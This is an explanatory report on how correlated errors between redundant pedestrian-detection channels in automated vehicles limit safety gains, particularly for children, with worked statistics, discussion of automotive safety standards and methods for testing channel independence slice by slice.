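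| Error correlation within each age group | Children missed by both | Adults missed by both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 0.7% | 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 13.2% | 1.4% | 9.4 |
| 0.3 | 17.6% | 2.9% | 6.1 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 26.1% | 5.2% | 5.0 |

The ratio of 17 therefore depends heavily on assuming conditional independence. It falls as the correlation rises, but only because adults lose proportionally more of their protection. Children also lose protection in absolute terms in every row after the first. Nobody has published the overlap for this pair by age. Simulator tests of other pairs implied correlations of at least 0.20 over all objects and error types, so assuming zero seems optimistic.

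The developer can't choose a second detector from separate miss rates alone, because a more accurate detector may share more of the first one's misses. In the same data, Cascade R-CNN missed only 26.57% of children. If the detectors' misses among children were independent, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN would both miss the same 6.9% of children, compared with 11.1% for Faster R-CNN and YOLOX. But Cascade R-CNN is closely related to Faster R-CNN and uses the same backbone, so their misses may be correlated. An error correlation of 0.21 among children would cancel Cascade R-CNN's advantage over YOLOX if YOLOX's misses were independent of Faster R-CNN's.

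### How a small correlation limits the gain

If both channels have the same miss rate p and their error correlation is ρ, the joint miss rate is p² + ρp(1 − p). For rare failures, 1 − p is almost 1, so Gottschalk and colleagues use the approximation

system failure ≈ ρp + p²

Adding the second channel then reduces failures by a factor of about 1/(ρ + p). This factor can't exceed 1/ρ, however reliable the channels become, so a correlation of 0.01 limits the improvement to about 100-fold. The table gives the reduction factor for three miss rates, using the exact formula.

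| Error correlation | Each channel misses 10% | Each misses 0.1% | Each misses one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A correlation of 0.01 hardly matters for two detectors that each miss 10% of people, but it removes nearly all the benefit of independence for two very reliable detectors. So as developers improve each detector, they need a lower correlation to get the full value of the second.

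A shared cause can be much rarer than the glare in the earlier example and still produce a correlation of 0.01. Suppose each channel misses one person in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, so both would miss one in a million. If a shared fault also makes both channels miss one person in 100,000, the joint miss rate rises to 11 in a million. The shared fault causes only about one in a hundred of each channel's misses, but it causes most of the joint misses. Possenti and colleagues describe software faults that could have this effect, such as frozen frames or delays that corrupt sensor data before the car combines them.

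A third channel raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that if the third channel's failures had a correlation of 0.01 with the joint failures of the first two, the maximum improvement would be about 1,000-fold.

Their main concern was the cost of testing. They estimated that proving a perception system much safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost more than €1 trillion. With two independent channels, each would need to meet only a much weaker target, and in the most favourable case about 52 million images would be enough. A correlation of 0.01 between the channels would raise that to at least 15 billion.

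To get nearly the full saving, developers would have to prove that the correlation is about as small as p. This takes roughly 3/p² test cases for 95% confidence, because the uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. But p² is also the whole system's target failure rate, and proving that rate directly takes about 3/p² cases without a failure. If p is one in 1,000, both approaches need around three million cases. The correlation depends on how often both channels fail at once, so measuring it requires enough data to include the same rare events as a direct test.

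Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that even the lowest correlation in their experiments with image classifiers would cut the testing needed by at most a factor of ten.

### False alarms and majority votes

Braking for either detector also adds false alarms. If F_A and F_B are the numbers of false alarms per image and F_both is the number they share, the total is

F_either = F_A + F_B − F_both

Suppose a system accepts every detection from either of two detectors, each of which produces 0.1 false alarms per image. The system would produce 0.2 false alarms per image if the detectors shared none and 0.1 if they shared all. Shared errors therefore mean fewer false alarms, but they also mean more misses, because the system misses a pedestrian only when both detectors do. Gottschalk and colleagues expect false alarms to increase as such a system adds detectors, although they didn't measure the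 increase for pedestrians.

Because a second detector adds false alarms, the benefit of redundancy should be measured by comparing misses at the same total number of false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each detector misses 20% of people at 0.1 false alarms per image and 25% at 0.05. At the first setting, two independent detectors would both miss 4% of people, but together they may produce twice as many false alarms as one. To keep the total at 0.1, the developer would have to use the second setting, where both would miss 6.25%. Alternatively, the developer could keep a single detector and lower its threshold until it also produced 0.2 false alarms per image, which would reduce its misses too.

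Developers can also reduce false alarms by requiring several detectors to agree, for example two out of three. Eckhardt and Lee studied majority votes of this kind. In one of their hypothetical examples, using five programs reduced the failure rate about 100-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold.

They also found that if more than half of the programs fail on an input, adding more programs makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong. This applies to some groups of pedestrians. In the study by Li and colleagues, the specialised detectors ALFNet, CSP and MGAN missed 83%, 76% and 69% of children at night. The table combines these three detectors, again assuming that their misses are unrelated within each group.

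| Rule | Children missed at night | Adults missed by day |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 69% | 27% |
| At least two of the three must find the person | 86% | 19% |
| One of the three is enough | 44% | 2% |

The vote misses fewer adults by day than the best single detector, but more children at night. The sample contains only 71 children at night, so the exact figures are uncertain. These detectors miss far more people than would be acceptable in a car, but even a better detector could miss more than half of a group that is particularly hard to detect, such as distant children behind parked cars. Adding similar detectors to the vote would then increase the number missed in that group, even while the average miss rate for all pedestrians fell.

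## What must developers show before they count channels as independent?

A developer who multiplies two channels' miss rates assumes that the channels fail independently. Automotive standards restrict when developers may rely on independence. However, the rules on splitting a requirement between channels concern faults, and a detector can miss a child without any fault.

### Splitting a safety requirement between two channels

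The ISO 26262 standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most stringent. A developer can use "ASIL decomposition" to replace one demanding requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels, such as one for a camera channel and one for a lidar channel. The standard's vocabulary, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), defines this as a split between elements with "sufficient independence". *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that without sufficient independence, both requirements keep the original level.

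Two kinds of dependent failure can undermine independence. In a common cause failure, a single event makes several elements fail, as when a voltage surge reaches both channels' computers. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. exida, a company that certifies automotive systems, quotes the 2011 edition's definition of dependent failures as those whose joint probability isn't the product of their separate probabilities. Comparing the joint probability with that product also reveals shared weaknesses in detectors.

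ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) contains the rules on decomposition and dependent failures, but it excludes systems' "nominal performance". A camera detector that works as its developers built it, but misses a half-hidden child, has not malfunctioned. Two channels with separate power supplies, computers and software could avoid the dependent failures the standard covers and still miss the same children.

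### Performance limits and triggering conditions

A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that occur without a fault. It applies to emergency intervention systems as well as to automated driving. The standard distinguishes a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor's limited range, from the triggering condition that turns it into dangerous behaviour. For the child behind the van, the performance insufficiency is the detector's poor performance on half-visible bodies, and the triggering condition is the van.

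The standard's term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" fits joint misses. It means an insufficiency that leads to dangerous behaviour only in combination with insufficiencies in other elements. One triggering condition can activate all of these insufficiencies, as when the van hides the child's legs from both sensors.

Developers also have to set criteria for acceptable risk. ISO's examples include a maximum number of incidents per hour and one accident per given number of kilometres. These are averages over everyone on the road. A car could meet such a criterion while protecting children much less well than adults, because children are a small share of pedestrians.

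### AI systems and safety cases

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, to make detailed requirements possible. The document instead focuses on principles for an assurance argument that the developer writes for each project.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies this approach to a camera system that recognises traffic signs. Developers must identify and report any case where the system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, the range of situations it may face. The system's mean average precision must be at least 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1, across set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The data must also cover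 every viable combination of these levels. If all were viable, there would be 1,728 combinations, and a dataset of 52,000 images would have about 30 for each.

This is close to requiring evidence for each attribute. A similar requirement for pedestrians could set a maximum miss rate for children at each level of occlusion. But Hawkins gives the list of conditions as an example, and it covers one camera component, not the errors that two channels share.

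The American standard UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. ULSE, the body responsible for the standard, says companies use it to build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a vehicle is safe. The extract from its scope on GlobalSpec includes the effects of incomplete or biased training and test data. That could cover a dataset with few children, but the wording sets no limit on how often a detector may miss children.

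The scopes and introductions of the three ISO documents don't mention a separate miss rate for each pedestrian attribute. The detailed clauses could still require one, but ISO/PAS 8800 is unlikely to contain a fixed list of attributes, given ISO's reasons for avoiding detailed requirements in it. Whether an attribute is examined therefore depends largely on whether the developer includes it in the safety argument or an assessor asks about it.

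### The case for separately built channels

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written on behalf of Intel, which then owned the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes a camera-only channel and a radar-and-lidar channel, each able to drive the car safely without the other. If a car merges the data from all three sensors into one channel, mud on the camera lens can undermine the whole result.

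The design is also meant to reduce testing. Weast's target is at most one safety-relevant sensing failure in 10 million hours, which would take far too much driving to prove directly. If the two channels are independent, each can fail once in 10,000 hours, and multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours. Weast estimates that 100 cars could test one channel to this 10,000-hour standard in a few months.

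Weast assumes independence without measuring it, but even a slight dependence would invalidate the calculation. To meet the target of 10 million hours between simultaneous failures of both channels, the radar-and-lidar channel can fail in at most one of every 1,000 hours in which the camera channel fails. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 camera failures with no simultaneous radar-and-lidar failure. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, that means 30 million hours of driving, as much as testing the target directly would take.

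Two channels are likely to miss the same pedestrian more often than independence would predict. Occlusion removes information from both sensors, the channels may learn from datasets with few children, and annotators can overlook the same hidden people in both datasets. In classifier experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, errors remained correlated despite separate training data and different architectures.

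Weast's proposal partly addresses occlusion by having the car follow a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, one of which calls for caution where visibility is limited. Near a parked van, the car would slow down in case someone stepped out, based on an estimate of how fast that person could move. This could protect the child even if both channels missed them, but it would not help a child in full view whom both detectors failed to recognise.

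Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, recommend diverse systems because the gains can be large, though they accept that the gains are usually smaller than independence would predict. They advise putting sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels, varying the training data and model designs, and basing estimates of failure correlation on experiments where possible.

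They also describe a practical problem with two channels. Their test vehicle, a modified golf cart, measured distance with a stereo camera and a lidar. A majority vote couldn't settle a disagreement between only two measurements, so they trusted the lidar more and used the camera as a check. This weakens the benefit of having two channels, because the vehicle can use the lidar's measurement even when the camera's is the correct one.

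### A test for each slice

Developers can test independence by running both channels on the same labelled scenes. They should choose the slices, the definition of a hit and the confidence thresholds before seeing any results, and the thresholds should be the ones the car will use. Hawkins had people outside the development team create the verification data, and added difficult combinations such as fog, low light and obscured signs. For a camera and lidar pair, the annotators need a separate record of who was present, such as a script for hired pedestrians. Otherwise, the count will leave out people who are invisible to both sensors.

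The test should score each channel per person rather than per video frame. Weast questions whether failing to identify an object in one frame out of 60 should count as a failure, and it usually shouldn't if the car still has time to brake. For the child behind the van, the test could record a miss if a channel has not reported the child by the time the car is 22 metres away.

The developer then counts the joint misses in each slice and compares them with the number expected from the two miss rates if the channels were independent. The table shows invented results. Its last column gives the highest joint miss rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

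| Slice | People | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Joint misses expected | Joint misses observed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in full view | 20,000 | 400 | 300 | 6 | 7 | 0.07% |
| Children | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 16 | 40 | 2.6% |
| Wheelchair users | 60 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.9% |

The adult result is consistent with independence. Among children, there are two and a half times as many joint misses as expected under independence, far too many to be chance, even though the error correlation is only 0.15. The developer therefore can't claim independence for children and should use the measured joint miss rate and its upper bound.

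The two detectors never missed the same wheelchair user, but this group provides the least evidence. Multiplying their miss rates gives an estimated joint miss rate of 0.8%, but the data are also consistent with a rate as high as 4.9%. The developer should use the higher figure because independence is unproven.

The expected number of joint misses is an estimate because it depends on two measured miss rates. Developers can compute a confidence interval for the difference between the observed and expected numbers with a bootstrap that resamples whole scenes.

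### What 300 children can prove

Suppose a larger test includes 300 children and finds no joint misses. If the true joint miss rate is q, and the children are independent cases, the chance of this result is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Gottschalk and colleagues derive a shortcut for such cases, in which the bound is about 3 divided by the number of cases.

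A bound of 1% on the joint miss rate is weak evidence of independence. If each channel misses 5% of children, independence predicts a joint miss rate of 0.25%. The test can't rule out a rate four times as high, which would mean an error correlation of about 0.16.

The developer can't count on a larger test having no joint misses, even if the channels are independent. Lowering the upper bound on the joint miss rate to 0.25% would take about 1,200 children and no joint misses, but two independent channels would be expected to miss three of those children together. A more realistic goal is to show that the joint miss rate is below 0.5%, twice the predicted rate. If the channels are independent, a test with about 3,900 children would have an 80% chance of showing this, and it could allow up to 12 joint misses.

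Testing many slices raises the requirement further, because each one adds a chance of passing by luck. Gottschalk and colleagues divide the permitted 5% error among several subsystems to handle a similar problem. With 20 slices, the same correction would raise the upper bound for 300 children from 1% to about 2%.

Even a large test on ordinary scenes may not include rare faults that disable both channels, so developers need the dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262 as well as the test for each slice.

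### Reducing joint misses

The obvious remedy for a slice with too many joint misses is more training data. Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that if developers can describe a weak slice in words, they know which images to collect or which existing examples to weight more heavily. The 2025 fine-tuning experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Khoshkdahan and colleagues suggest that this can reduce some weaknesses but make others worse.

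Both experiments measured one detector at a time, so they don't show whether a pair would have fewer joint misses. Suppose a camera detector misses 30 of 100 children and a lidar detector misses 20, including 10 whom the camera detector also misses. Retraining halves the lidar detector's misses to 10. Joint misses stay at 10 if it now finds the children only it used to miss, but fall to zero if it finds the children both detectors missed. Developers should therefore choose training examples from the people both channels miss, and then count joint misses again.

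Developers can also choose a different second channel. The most useful figure for comparing candidates is the share of the first channel's misses that each candidate also misses. Suppose the first channel misses 10% of children. One candidate misses 8% of all children but 60% of those the first channel misses, so the joint miss rate is 6%. A second candidate misses 15% of all children but 25% of those the first channel misses, so the joint miss rate is 2.5%. The second candidate is the better backup for children, even though it misses more of them overall.

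Developers could also add a specialised detector for a difficult subset of cases, such as children. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experiment with a small radio-controlled car in which one model classified the track as straight or corner, then passed control to a model trained for that part. In early offline tests, this worked significantly better than a single model, but the first model sometimes selected the wrong specialist. A system with a special detector for children would have a similar weakness if it first had to recognise that a child was present. Running the special detector on every image would avoid this, but would require more computation and possibly produce more false alarms.

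Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that retraining can improve a model's average performance while introducing new errors. After each change, developers should repeat the test in every slice, using people who were not in the training data or the previous test.

If the joint miss rate for a slice remains too high or too uncertain, the developer can limit what the car does. The measures in ISO 21448 include restricting functions and handing control to the driver. For example, a car could drive more slowly past parked vehicles or near schools, which would shorten its braking distance and give both channels more time to detect a child.

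The standard also covers monitoring after release, but joint misses are hard to find this way because neither channel reports anything at the time. Some could still be found when a channel later detects the person at closer range. If the car has stored its recent sensor data, engineers can then check whether both channels missed that person at 22 metres.
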